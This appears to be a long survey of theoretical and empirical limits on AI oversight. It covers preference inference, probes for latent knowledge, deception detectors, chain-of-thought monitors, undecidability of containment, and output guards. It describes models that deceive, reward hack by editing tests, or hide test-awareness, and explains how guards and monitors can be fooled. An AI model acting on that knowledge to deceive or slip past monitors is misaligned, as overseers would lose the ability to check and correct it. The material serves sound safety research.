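Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could represent the true explanation by a single 0. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by requiring a language that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as reversing a sign or finding the action with the highest score.

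They also argue that the explanation people would accept is considerably longer than the crude ones. They call this a conjecture because no one has formally defined an acceptable explanation. Such an explanation would have to describe Ana's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of a person's biases would have to include the size of that difference and the reason for it. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, which suggests that the behaviour alone does not contain this information. If describing the biases takes 5,000 bits more than the crude explanations need, weighting explanations by simplicity makes the acceptable one about 2^5000 times less probable than any of the crude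 ones.

A machine that tries to help a person can incur high regret, which is the difference between the reward the person gets and the most they could have had. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the machine does, its regret under some possible reward function is at least half the largest possible regret. Suppose the largest possible regret is 20, under a reward function that gives the best course of action 10 and the worst −10. If the machine's course of action scores 0 or less, it falls at least 10 short of the best. If it scores more than 0, reversing the sign of every score makes the worst course the best, and the machine falls more than 10 short of it.

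We can still predict what Ana will do, because all the explanations agree about that. Likewise, if two accounts of an AI system's goals predict the same actions in every situation, a safety tester doesn't need to choose between them. Belrose and Pope go further and treat talk of an AI's goals as just a way of describing patterns in its behaviour. But a machine that has to act on Ana's behalf does need to choose, because it should bring her cake if she is fully rational but not if she is giving in to temptation.

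### What modest assumptions can recover

People do infer one another's preferences, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals and mistakes are reasonable, and that nobody could have learned these from observing behaviour alone. They hope that a few minimal assumptions will allow a machine to infer the rest from enough data, but their theorem leaves open how strong the assumptions need to be.

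One common assumption is noisy rationality, under which people choose each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so they choose better options more often. If Ana chooses cake over fruit 73% of the time, she values cake more than fruit by ln(73/27), or about 1 unit. This rules out the anti-rational and indifferent explanations. The size of a unit depends on how noisy her choices are, and adding the same amount to every value leaves the probabilities unchanged, but neither affects which option she prefers.

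A sequence of choices is harder to interpret, even when the person choosing is perfectly rational. Someone who goes to the dentist may enjoy the visit or may value healthy teeth, and the visit alone does not show which. Seeing whether they still go when the visit would not improve their teeth would settle it. Armstrong and Mindermann report that this ambiguity disappears if an observer can watch optimal behaviour under every possible relation between actions and consequences. The problem they study remains even then, because it comes from not knowing how rational the person is.

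People also depart from noisy rationality in systematic ways. A smoker who wants to stop may still light up at 90% of opportunities, and the formula will give a preference for smoking of about 2.2 units. With more observations, the machine will assign a higher probability to this wrong answer. A weaker assumption may do better: if researchers already know what people want in some situations, they can use those situations to learn how people's planning goes wrong, then apply the result where the goals are unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an early attempt, which started from noisy rationality and adapted to fit the person's systematic errors. This approach works only to the extent that people make the same kinds of mistake in both sets of situations.

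Programmers often supply normative assumptions without noticing. A company that wants to remove clickbait from its site has to find articles that people click on but would rather not see. Click data shows only which articles people click on, so employees label the unwanted ones using their own ideas about which clicks are mistakes. These ideas are mostly good enough because employees and readers are alike in the relevant ways.

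Santos-Grueiro notes that inferring goals from behaviour also requires that the behaviour not depend on how the data are collected. If Ana orders fruit whenever a researcher is watching, even a researcher with a correct theory of her rationality will wrongly infer what she wants when she is alone.

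## Reading a model's beliefs from its internal states

A model contains more information than its behaviour in tests, which may leave two policies indistinguishable. If two models with the same design behave differently in any situation, their parameters must differ, and a developer can read every parameter. Looking inside a model therefore removes the ambiguity in principle, but the numbers there have no labels, so someone has to work out which of them represent what the model treats as true.

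### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to read a model's beliefs using consistency alone. As a network processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one ending with "Yes" and the other with "No". The probe converts the activations for each text into a probability that the text is true. Since exactly one of the texts is true, the two probabilities should add up to 1.

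The texts also differ in a way unrelated to truth, because one ends with "Yes" and the other with "No". To remove this difference, the method subtracts the average activations of the "Yes" texts from the activations of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts.

Let p be the probability for the "Yes" text and q the probability for the "No" text. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average, over all questions, of

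(p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)².

The first term measures inconsistency. A probe could make it zero by always answering 0.5, so the second term penalises a lack of confidence.

| p | q | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows give opposite answers but have the same total, so the method can sort answers into two groups, but the formula does not determine which group is true. Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy on their test questions. They noted that conjunctions could in principle identify the true group without labels. Joining a statement from each group with "and" produces a false statement, which belongs in the false group.

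Across five models and ten data sets, the probes were right 71.2% of the time on average. The models' own answers, corrected for a bias towards one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and probes trained with correct labels were right 83.7% of the time. The researchers also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This reduced one model's accuracy (UnifiedQA) from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The activations evidently contained information that was missing from the model's answers.

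### Any yes-or-no feature can be consistent

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to have this consistency. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can have it. For example, a probe could output p = 1 and q = 0 when a question contains an even number of letters, and p = 0 and q = 1 when it does not. Both terms are then zero for every question, which is the best possible score. The same construction works for any other yes-or-no feature.

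Their second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. Suppose p becomes 1 − p and q becomes 1 − q for any chosen set of questions. Values of 0.9 and 0.2, for example, become 0.1 and 0.8. Their sum changes from 1.1 to 0.9, which is equally far from one, so the consistency term stays the same. The confidence term also stays the same, after a small correction so that it treats probabilities near one like those near zero. With 1,000 questions, there are 2^1000 ways to assign the answers, and for each of them some probe achieves the same score as the original. This is possible because consistency connects only the two texts about a single question. It doesn't connect the answers to different questions, just as it did not connect separate coin tosses.

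The theorems show that such probes exist but don't show that training will find them. The probes Burns and colleagues used can detect only features that a weighted sum of activations reveals. Which of these features a probe learns depends on its inductive bias. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, training each probe from 50 random starting points.

One experiment tested probes on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, by adding either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, which is chance, and many probes identified the added word perfectly. In a second experiment, the prompt included the sentence "Alice thinks it is positive" or its opposite, again at random, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. In a third, the prompt showed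 Alice naming the wrong topic for texts about companies because she opposed capitalism. Nearly half the probes then gave Alice's answer for new texts about companies, while still answering correctly about other topics.

Farquhar and colleagues do not claim that the probes found Alice's beliefs. In the second experiment, a probe might only have detected whether the last word of the text matched the word in her opinion. That feature is also consistent, because it takes opposite values on the two texts.

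Probes trained with correct labels worked well in all the experiments, so the internal states still contained the information about the reviews. Principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the direction in which data vary most, gave similar answers to contrast-consistent search even though it ignores consistency. This suggests that both methods find whatever is most prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) gives the same diagnosis, explaining that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the texts, but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge.

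A stricter requirement, covering conjunctions and logical consequences, would exclude features such as the number of letters, but not the beliefs of another person whose opinions are consistent. Representing many such sets of beliefs would help a language model predict what different political groups, cultures or famous people write. Burns suggested that there might be few enough candidates to list and examine. If there were only ten, four well-chosen questions with known answers could single one out, but those answers would be labels, which the method was designed to avoid.

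Contrast-consistent search is now mainly of historical interest. The most common proposal for detecting deception is to train a probe on examples that people have labelled honest or deceptive. Newer tools translate activations into ordinary sentences.

### Two reporters that fit the same labels

Labels may not determine which feature a probe, or another method of reading activations, has learned. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain the difficulty with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a series of actions. People approve plans whose predicted video looks good. But the video also looks good if the plan replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera.

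To forecast the video correctly in such a case, the predictor must somehow represent the interference. The developers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer.

Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into terms people use. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video. They give the same answers as long as the people labeling the training cases are right. When the system carries out a plan that would fool those people, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes.

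Mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator. If 1% of 10,000 labels are wrong, a perfect direct translator's answers differ from 100 labels, while a perfect human simulator reproduces every mistake. Adding more labels of the same kind strengthens the evidence for the human simulator, even though it is the wrong reporter.

The developers are in the same position as the learner that saw answers only for odd numbers. Assuming the right reporter is simple helps only if translating the predictor's state is simpler than imitating a person, which depends on how the predictor represents the world. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers cases where the human simulator is much simpler and faster. It discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers respond more to changes in the predictor's state, and gives a counterexample where a human simulator also earns that reward.

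Experimenters could stage a case in which the camera is misleading and label it correctly. This would help, just as labelled falsehoods help a learner that has seen only truths. It would rule out a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer, but not one that imitates the experimenters, because a plan they could not understand would still fool them.

Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, however unlikely that case is. Their argument therefore shows that fitting the labels does not guarantee honesty, but it does not prove that an honest reporter is impossible. They thought it plausible that direct translation would be the most natural way for a reporter to answer, and saw little reason to believe the problem was insurmountable.

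### Why reliable examples of deception are scarce

Before relying on a deception detector, a developer needs to measure how much deception it catches, which requires examples that are definitely deceptive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, Google DeepMind, 2025) argues that the necessary examples do not yet exist. The paper is about strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. This excludes hallucinations and other false statements made without that aim.

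It is hard to tell whether a model is trying to mislead someone or has only learned a response. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. If developers train a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, it has probably learned to respond to the name, without aiming to make Alice believe anything. To tell which is happening, researchers have to change what the other party seems to know and see whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

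Role-play also makes it harder to tell whether a model is being deceptive. In one prompt from a benchmark called MASK, the model is a Secret Service agent guarding a facility under the White House, and nobody else knows about an incident there. The president asks whether there has been a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its own posture and expression, as a novelist would. When Smith and colleagues asked what job the writer of such prompts most likely had, the model often answered AI safety researcher or AI engineer. The model may not be deceiving the user, just as an actor who speaks false lines is not deceiving the audience.

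A prompt may also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. If the first prompt changed the model's belief about its identity, "I am Qwen" was a mistaken but honest answer, and a detector that reported no lie would be right.

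Mislabelled examples can make a useless detector look good. Suppose a test set has 100 examples labelled deceptive, of which 90 are role-play and 10 are strategic deception. A detector that recognises only role-play catches 90% of the set but none of the strategic deception it is meant to find.

Smith and colleagues examine five ways around the shortage.

| Workaround | Advantage | Remaining difficulty |
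|---|---|---|
| Detect statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its aim | Such statements are easier to produce than strategic deception | Researchers must still establish what the model believes, and decide whether fiction counts |
| Take labels from the model's written reasoning | A written plan to deceive is usually clear evidence | Deception that the model does not write down gets the label "honest" |
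| Train a chosen belief into a model, then study lies about it | Researchers know which belief they tried to add | They must still check that the model holds the belief, and training may produce only a reflex |
| Study models that carry out realistic tasks | A model's actions can contradict its words | Many other explanations may fit, and current models may not deceive strategically in such settings |
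| Train on simple deception and hope that the detector generalises | This has worked elsewhere in machine learning | Nobody can confirm it without examples of strategic deception |

They consider all five useful but doubt that they are enough. The problem resembles the one with Ana's cake. Anyone who knows two of the three things, an agent's beliefs, desires and actions, can often infer the third. Researchers can usually assume that an animal wants food or safety and infer its beliefs from its actions, but a language model's beliefs and desires are both uncertain.

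Even perfect labels would not guarantee a working detector, because deception may have no common internal sign. Smith and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that is just an enormous table of stored replies. Some of the replies may be lies, but the table stores them in the same way as the rest. A chess program is a more realistic example. It may often play a certain kind of attack without representing that attack internally, because it chooses each move by a separate search. Whether deception in language models has a consistent internal sign is an empirical question.

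### Detectors that see only responses

Many reasoning models write out a chain of thought, or series of steps, before they answer. Developers read these steps to check what a model is doing, but the model may not have used them to reach its answer. One way to check is to alter the text and see how the answer changes. Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) prove in *SIFT* that a detector using only a fixed set of such interventions gives the same score to a mechanism that relies on the written steps and one that doesn't, if both respond identically to every intervention in the set.

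As in Santos-Grueiro's theorem about tests, the two mechanisms are observationally equivalent, so a larger detector or more data from the same interventions cannot distinguish them.

A model might calculate 17 × 24 by writing 340 + 68 = 408. If we only reword the steps, a model that uses them and a model that worked out the answer separately will both still answer 408. Changing 68 to 78 could distinguish them, because a model that adds the written numbers will answer 418. Mohammad and colleagues conclude that richer interventions or access to internal states could distinguish mechanisms that a narrower test cannot, though these introduce their own assumptions.

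Their experiments show that access to internal states falls well short of solving the problem. They built a detector that tracks a model's activations through its layers and reasoning steps, and compared it with others on 14,996 chains of thought. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, detectors scored only 0.52 to 0.66 when transferred to a different model. Over 80% of the disagreement between a detector's verdicts came from random variation between runs rather than changes in the kind of text. On a combined measure of stability and sensitivity, the new detector scored 0.72, compared with 0.71 for four combined runs of an ordinary detector. The new detector also gave no verdict in 51% of cases.

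### How laboratories use internal monitors now

Monitors that read internal states have become more important because written reasoning is becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

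The update, published on 3 December 2026, moves Anthropic's interpretability team away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Some current monitors look for behaviour that is easier to label than deception. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model gets a reward without doing the task as intended. The company found a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour. Reviewers can often check whether an agent was reward hacking from what it did, such as editing the tests its code had to pass, without knowing what it believed.

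Other tools put activations into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in text and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested when its output did not mention this. The researchers supported these findings with independent methods.

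That extra evidence matters because the training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful description. If the first copy swapped "true" and "false" and the second interpreted them the same way, the reconstruction could be just as good. Both copies start from a model that already uses English normally, so such a swap is unlikely, but subtler errors could also survive if they don't make the reconstruction worse. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training.

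The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood. Lindsey, at Anthropic, considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations.

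## Deciding whether outputs and programs are safe

An AI system's code and parameters determine what it does on every input, apart from any random numbers it uses. Even a developer who has both still has to work out what the system will do. Several theorems, all based on the halting problem, show that no program can work this out for every system.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Suppose a program H can correctly report, for any program and any input, whether the program halts on that input. Then we can write another program, D, that takes the code of a program P and uses H to find out whether P halts when given its own code as input. If H reports that P halts, D loops forever. If H reports that P runs forever, D halts.

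When D runs on its own code, it loops forever if H reports that it halts, and it halts if H reports that it runs forever. H is wrong either way, so no such program exists.

Many individual programs are still easy to judge. For example, a program that only prints one word will halt. For a single program and input, the correct answer is either yes or no, so either a program that always answers yes or one that always answers no is correct. Undecidability arises only when one program has to be right about infinitely many cases.

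Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953 to almost every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem covers any property that depends only on a program's behaviour and that some programs have and others lack. No program can decide, for every program it is given, whether that program has such a property. The theorem applies to whether a program ever sends an email, but not to whether it has fewer than 100 lines, because that depends on the program's text.

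The proof turns a question about halting into a question about the property. For any program M, we can write a new program that runs M without sending anything, then sends an email. The new program sends an email exactly when M halts, so a perfect detector of email-sending programs would solve the halting problem. The same construction works for any property that a do-nothing program lacks. If a do-nothing program has the property, the argument applies to its negation.

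A time limit makes the question decidable. For example, running a program for a million steps shows whether it sends an email within those steps.

### From halting to harm

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this argument to harm. It describes a program, HaltHarm, that takes any program and an input for it, runs that program on the input in isolation, and then runs a routine that harms people. HaltHarm therefore does harm exactly when the program it was given halts, so a checker that could always tell whether a program will do harm on a given input would solve the halting problem. The paper concludes that no program can contain a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than the best human minds, if containing it means letting it act exactly when it will do no harm.

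The proof rules out a procedure that works for all programs and inputs, but a developer needs to know whether one particular system is safe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, makes this objection by analogy with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which argues that powerful AI systems are uncontainable, describes the proof as holding "only for arbitrary programs".

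This objection is right but incomplete, because HaltHarm is a single program and only its inputs vary. If a system runs whatever code it receives and does harm depending on the result, then whether it will do harm on a given input is undecidable, even if it is the only system anyone wants to check. Alfonseca and colleagues therefore assume that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program, and that its programming language includes an operation that harms people.

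These assumptions are not enough for their conclusion. Both hold for a program that simulates any code it receives but only prints the result and never uses the harmful operation. We can know that this program is harmless on every input without solving the halting problem. The conclusion also requires that the simulated code can trigger the harm, which developers may be able to prevent. CSER goes further and suggests designing AI systems not to run arbitrary code at all.

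Alfonseca and colleagues reject restrictions on programs because a superintelligence would be written in a fully general language and take the state of the world as input. But a general language can express simple programs as well as intractable ones, and engineers have verified an entire operating-system kernel. CSER does accept that a program can be predictable in principle but too complex to predict in practice. Alfonseca and colleagues' practical conclusion is also milder than their title. They say that a method for deciding whether a machine is harmful will, at best, have an arbitrarily small but nonzero error rate.

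### When an exact filter exists

Developers often check a model's outputs one at a time instead of trying to classify the whole system. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) identifies exactly when a filter that checks outputs this way can be perfect. In the paper, a policy is a set of forbidden strings. A guard is a program that reads a prompt and the model's output, always halts, and either blocks the output or passes it. An exact guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one.

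They prove that if the model can output every finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable. If the policy is decidable, a guard can run the program that decides it. Conversely, given an exact guard, we can decide whether a string w is forbidden by trying every combination of prompt and random seed until the model outputs w. This search always ends because the model can output every string. The guard's verdict on that prompt and output is then the answer.

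If the policy is undecidable, every guard is wrong about infinitely many strings, since a table of corrections could fix any finite number of errors and make the policy decidable. For the same reason, a guard that never passes a forbidden string must block infinitely many permitted ones. For every randomised guard, there is also a string on which it is wrong with probability at least one half.

By the theorem, a restriction on the world therefore removes the impossibility exactly when it makes the line between forbidden and permitted outputs computable. The table shows whether that line is computable for some policies.

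| Forbidden outputs | Decidable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Text containing a phrase from a fixed list | Yes | A program can scan the text |
| False statements of arithmetic | No | Gödel's incompleteness theorem |
| False statements of arithmetic that use addition but not multiplication | Yes | A program can decide all such statements |
| Programs that would perform a harmful action | No | Rice's theorem |
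| The same, if the model outputs only programs with a time limit that is computable from their text | Yes | A guard can run each program until its limit |
| Messages that would lead an idealised recipient to perform a harmful action | No | The recipient carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory |

The last case would apply to a person only if that person would faithfully carry out every program encoded in a message. Amer and colleagues therefore warn that it is not a theorem about manipulating people.

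### Rare errors, short outputs and listed actions

Infinitely many errors can still be rare, as with language model hallucinations. For any source of outputs, some finite set of strings accounts for more than 99% of its outputs. A guard can pass the permitted strings in this set and block everything else. It never passes a forbidden output, and it blocks a permitted one less than 1% of the time. Such a guard exists for every policy, so the theorem places no lower limit on the average error rate. But to build the guard, someone has to find out which strings in the set are permitted, and if the policy is undecidable, no single program can do this for every finite set.

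A low average error rate also gives little protection against people who search for the errors. Suppose attackers account for one use in 1,000, get a forbidden output past the guard 10% of the time, and cause at least $1 million of damage each time they succeed. The expected loss is then at least $100 per use, however well the guard does with ordinary users. This calculation applies to decidable policies too.

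Real models have a maximum output length, so they cannot output every string and the theorem does not apply to them directly. With finitely many possible outputs, a finite table listing the correct verdict for each is an exact guard. If the policy is undecidable, no program can produce the right table for every maximum length, but this does not rule out an exact guard for any particular model. How much computation it takes to find one is a separate problem.

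Exact enforcement can be easy when the harm consists of specific actions. For example, a bank might forbid an AI agent to transfer more than $10,000. No program can decide from an agent's code, for every possible agent, whether it will ever attempt such a transfer. But a monitor that sees each action before it happens, and can stop it, only has to recognise a forbidden transfer when the agent attempts one.

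The same approach works for sequences of actions, such as several smaller transfers that together exceed the limit. Amer and colleagues prove that an exact monitor exists if and only if the set of forbidden sequences is decidable. If the forbidden action is delivering a harmful program to someone else, the monitor has to judge that program before it runs, and the original difficulty returns.

Amer and colleagues recommend that rules about the meaning or effect of outputs specify an acceptable error rate for a stated kind of use and attacker. They also object to treating excessive blocking as harmless, because a blocked output might have contained a warning or a remedy.

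### Building only systems that halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that no program can determine whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned. They propose that developers start with a finite set of components that they have proved to be aligned, and combine them only in ways that preserve alignment. Developers could build infinitely many systems this way, each guaranteed to be aligned.

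In one design by Melo and colleagues, a judge program checks every output before the system releases it, and the system replaces any rejected output with a fallback that the judge accepts. The system then never releases a rejected output, as long as the model and the judge always halt. Ordinary neural networks do, because they perform a fixed amount of calculation on each input. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the fallback may make the system less accurate and that defining the judge is the main difficulty. By the exact-filter theorem, a perfect judge for a model that can output any string exists only if the policy is decidable.

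An agent that calls a model in a loop may run forever, even though each call halts. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent to stop after a set number of steps, and a penalty that grows with running time until it exceeds any possible reward. If the reward is at most 100 and the penalty after t hours is e^(0.1t), the penalty exceeds the reward after about 46 hours. Unlike the counter, which stops the agent whatever its aims are, the penalty works only if the agent actually tries to maximise reward minus penalty, and testers find such claims about a system's aims hard to verify.

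Melo and colleagues say that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable, though it does not make a system aligned. But alignment can remain undecidable if inputs can have any length. For any program M, we can build a system that takes a number n, runs M for n steps, and misbehaves if and only if M has halted by then. This system halts on every input, yet it misbehaves on some input exactly when M halts, so deciding whether all such systems are aligned would solve the halting problem. A fixed limit on the total number of steps avoids this, because the system can then read only a limited amount of input, which leaves finitely many cases to check. The networks that Melo and colleagues use as their example also avoid the problem, because their inputs have a fixed size.

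In theory, the proposal always loses some generality. If a program can list all the permitted systems, and they all halt, the diagonal argument produces a computable function that none of them computes. Nobody is likely to need this function. In practice, a step limit can also interrupt useful work. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) note in an earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, that a penalty for running too long would reduce a system's capabilities over time.

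Some tasks, such as controlling a power grid, have no natural end. Developers could restart the system whenever it reaches its limit, but this creates another loop around it. A guarantee about each run does not rule out harm that builds up over many runs.

### Certifying a system that changes itself

A guarantee for one version of a system may not hold for the next. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no algorithm can keep certifying a general system as it modifies itself. The paper defines a general system as one that can run any program and modify itself without restriction. An update rule is a program that turns the code of each version into the code of the next. The new version's behavior may depend on the old version's behavior, but not on how the old version's code was written.

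The central theorem applies Rice's theorem to the property "the update leaves this program's safety status unchanged". If some programs have this property and others lack it, no program can decide which ones have it. The formal statement also requires programs that never output anything to count as unsafe, which is odd for a definition of safety, but the argument does not depend on this requirement.

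Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can decide whether a system already known to be safe will still be safe after the next update, and that lasting certification is possible only once a system's behaviour has stopped changing. Neither conclusion follows from the theorem.

For example, suppose a program is safe if it answers a certain question with a number other than 100, and each update adds 1 to its answers. This meets the theorem's conditions, because a program that answers 99 becomes unsafe and one that never answers remains unsafe. But if a tester already knows that a program is safe, they can run it to get its answer, and the next version will be unsafe only if that answer is 99. A program that first answers 101 stays safe forever, even though each update changes its answer. The undecidable cases are programs that might never answer.

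The first conclusion is true for some other update rules. If an update makes a system harmful exactly when its old version would have finished a certain calculation, predicting whether the update is harmful requires solving the halting problem. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem no longer applies if developers allow only a small, fixed set of changes, though this would somewhat limit self-improvement. For instance, a developer might let a model learn but keep the monitor that limits its actions outside the model's control.

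Another theorem in the paper is about testing. At each stage, a verifier tests the system on a finite set of inputs, which a fixed rule determines in advance, and approves the system if it behaves correctly on all of them. For every such verifier, there is a sequence of systems that behave correctly on exactly those inputs and wrongly on all others, so the verifier approves every version even though none is safe.

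Every system in this sequence is computable, so assuming a computable world does not rule the sequence out. But whoever builds it must know the test inputs in advance. Systems this bad would almost certainly fail if testers drew inputs at random from ordinary use after each version was complete. The theorem also does not cover a verifier that reads the system's code and checks a proof about it.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that a second AI system cannot solve the problem by supervising the first. An adequate supervisor would also have to be general and able to modify itself, so it would need its own supervisor, and so on. But a capable system can supply a proof that its action is safe, and a small, unchanging program can check that proof. The paper discusses this method, known as proof-carrying code, and notes that it prevents the system from taking safe actions whose proofs are too long.

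The paper also objects to Melo and colleagues' proposal, arguing that no program can certify a safety property across all possible finite systems. But a developer normally needs a certificate only for the systems that will actually run. Gumbau Mezquita grants that no general theorem can determine whether a particular system ever becomes unsafe without detection, and that this is an empirical question.

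### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Allowing a system to abstain removes many impossibility results, but Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove one that remains. It depends on three strict definitions:

- A system is accurate if every answer it gives is correct. It may say "don't know" as often as it likes.
- People trust a system if they assume that it is accurate.
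- A system has human-level reasoning if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person can prove the solution.

No system can meet all three. The proof uses a program G that runs the AI system on the question of whether G halts. If the system answers yes, G loops forever, and otherwise G stops. A yes would be false, so an accurate system never gives that answer, and G therefore halts. Anyone who assumes that the system is accurate can prove this, but the system itself cannot say it. (This version assumes that the system always produces some output, and the full proof removes that assumption.)

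Unlike Rice's theorem, this result has a version for questions with a time limit. For any number of steps T, some program does not halt within T steps, and anyone who trusts the system can give a short proof of this. An accurate system must abstain from answering whether that program halts within T steps, unless it runs for almost T steps. If T is 10^18 and the system performs a billion steps per second, running that long takes about 32 years.

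Panigrahy and Sharan also relax the definition of accuracy to let the system state probabilities up to 0.25 away from the true ones. Under this definition, some program provably halts with probability at least 99%, but the system always abstains on it. This result assumes that the system itself always halts.

The definition of human-level reasoning is so strict that people do not meet it either. Ana cannot truthfully assert the sentence "Ana will never assert this sentence", because asserting it would make it false. If she never says anything false, she will never assert it, so Bob can assert it truthfully. This does not mean that Bob reasons better than Ana. Similarly, a second AI system that assumes the first is accurate can work out that G halts. The theorem therefore shows a difference between a system and anyone else, human or machine, who assumes that the system is accurate. Panigrahy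 and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior in general.

The definitions also restrict the system to answering that a program always halts, that it does not, or "don't know". If it could also answer "G halts if I am accurate", it would state everything that people who trust it have proved. That answer would be true and would not make G loop, because G loops only after an unconditional yes. People who conclude that G halts without the condition are relying on their trust in the system, and if that trust is misplaced, G may not halt.

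No current language model is accurate in this sense, since they all make mistakes. The definition fits a system that answers only when it has a machine-checked proof, and such a system would have to abstain on G. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that a system like this could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also suggest that programs like G may become less far-fetched as AI systems become more general, because G works by calling the AI system. An attacker might write code that calls an AI system and does the opposite of what it predicts, though few other programmers would.

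## The cost of checking finite systems

Rice's theorem does not apply to neural networks with fixed parameters and inputs of a fixed size, because in principle someone could check such a network by trying every input. Even for small images, there are far too many possible inputs to try, so checking is practical only if some other method is much faster.

### Why exact verification is hard

Many neural networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit computes a weighted sum x of earlier values and outputs max(0, x), so it is on when x is positive and off otherwise. If we fix which units are on, the network reduces to a linear formula, and linear programming can quickly check whether the output ever leaves a permitted range. But n units can be on or off in up to 2^n combinations, which is about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units.

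*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) states that verifying even simple properties of ReLU neural networks is NP-complete. This means that a violation is quick to confirm once found, and that a fast method for finding violations would also give a fast way to solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. The second part holds because a network can encode the satisfiability problem, which asks whether a logical formula can be true.

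If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the unit max(0, c − a − b) outputs 1 when the clause "a or b or not c" is false and 0 when it is true. With one such unit for each clause, the outputs add up to zero exactly when every clause is true. The inputs might also be fractions, so the network adds x − max(0, 2x − 1) for each input x, which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The total can then reach zero if and only if some choice of true and false satisfies the formula. A program that could quickly decide, for any network, whether its output can reach zero could therefore quickly solve every satisfiability problem, which is impossible if P ≠ NP.

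A single input is enough to show that a network violates a property, but there may be no comparably short proof that a network satisfies it. If short proofs always existed, then all Boolean formulas that can never be true would also have short proofs of that fact, and most complexity theorists doubt that they do.

Like the hard problems in Xu and colleagues' list, this is a worst case. The hard networks encode hard formulas, and a network trained to steer an aircraft need not resemble them. Many units are also always on or always off for the inputs being checked. If inputs x and y lie between 0 and 1, for example, the unit max(0, x + y + 1) is always on and max(0, x − y − 2) is always off, so only a unit such as max(0, x − y) requires the verifier to consider both cases. If such bounds settle 280 of 300 units, the other 20 leave about a million cases.

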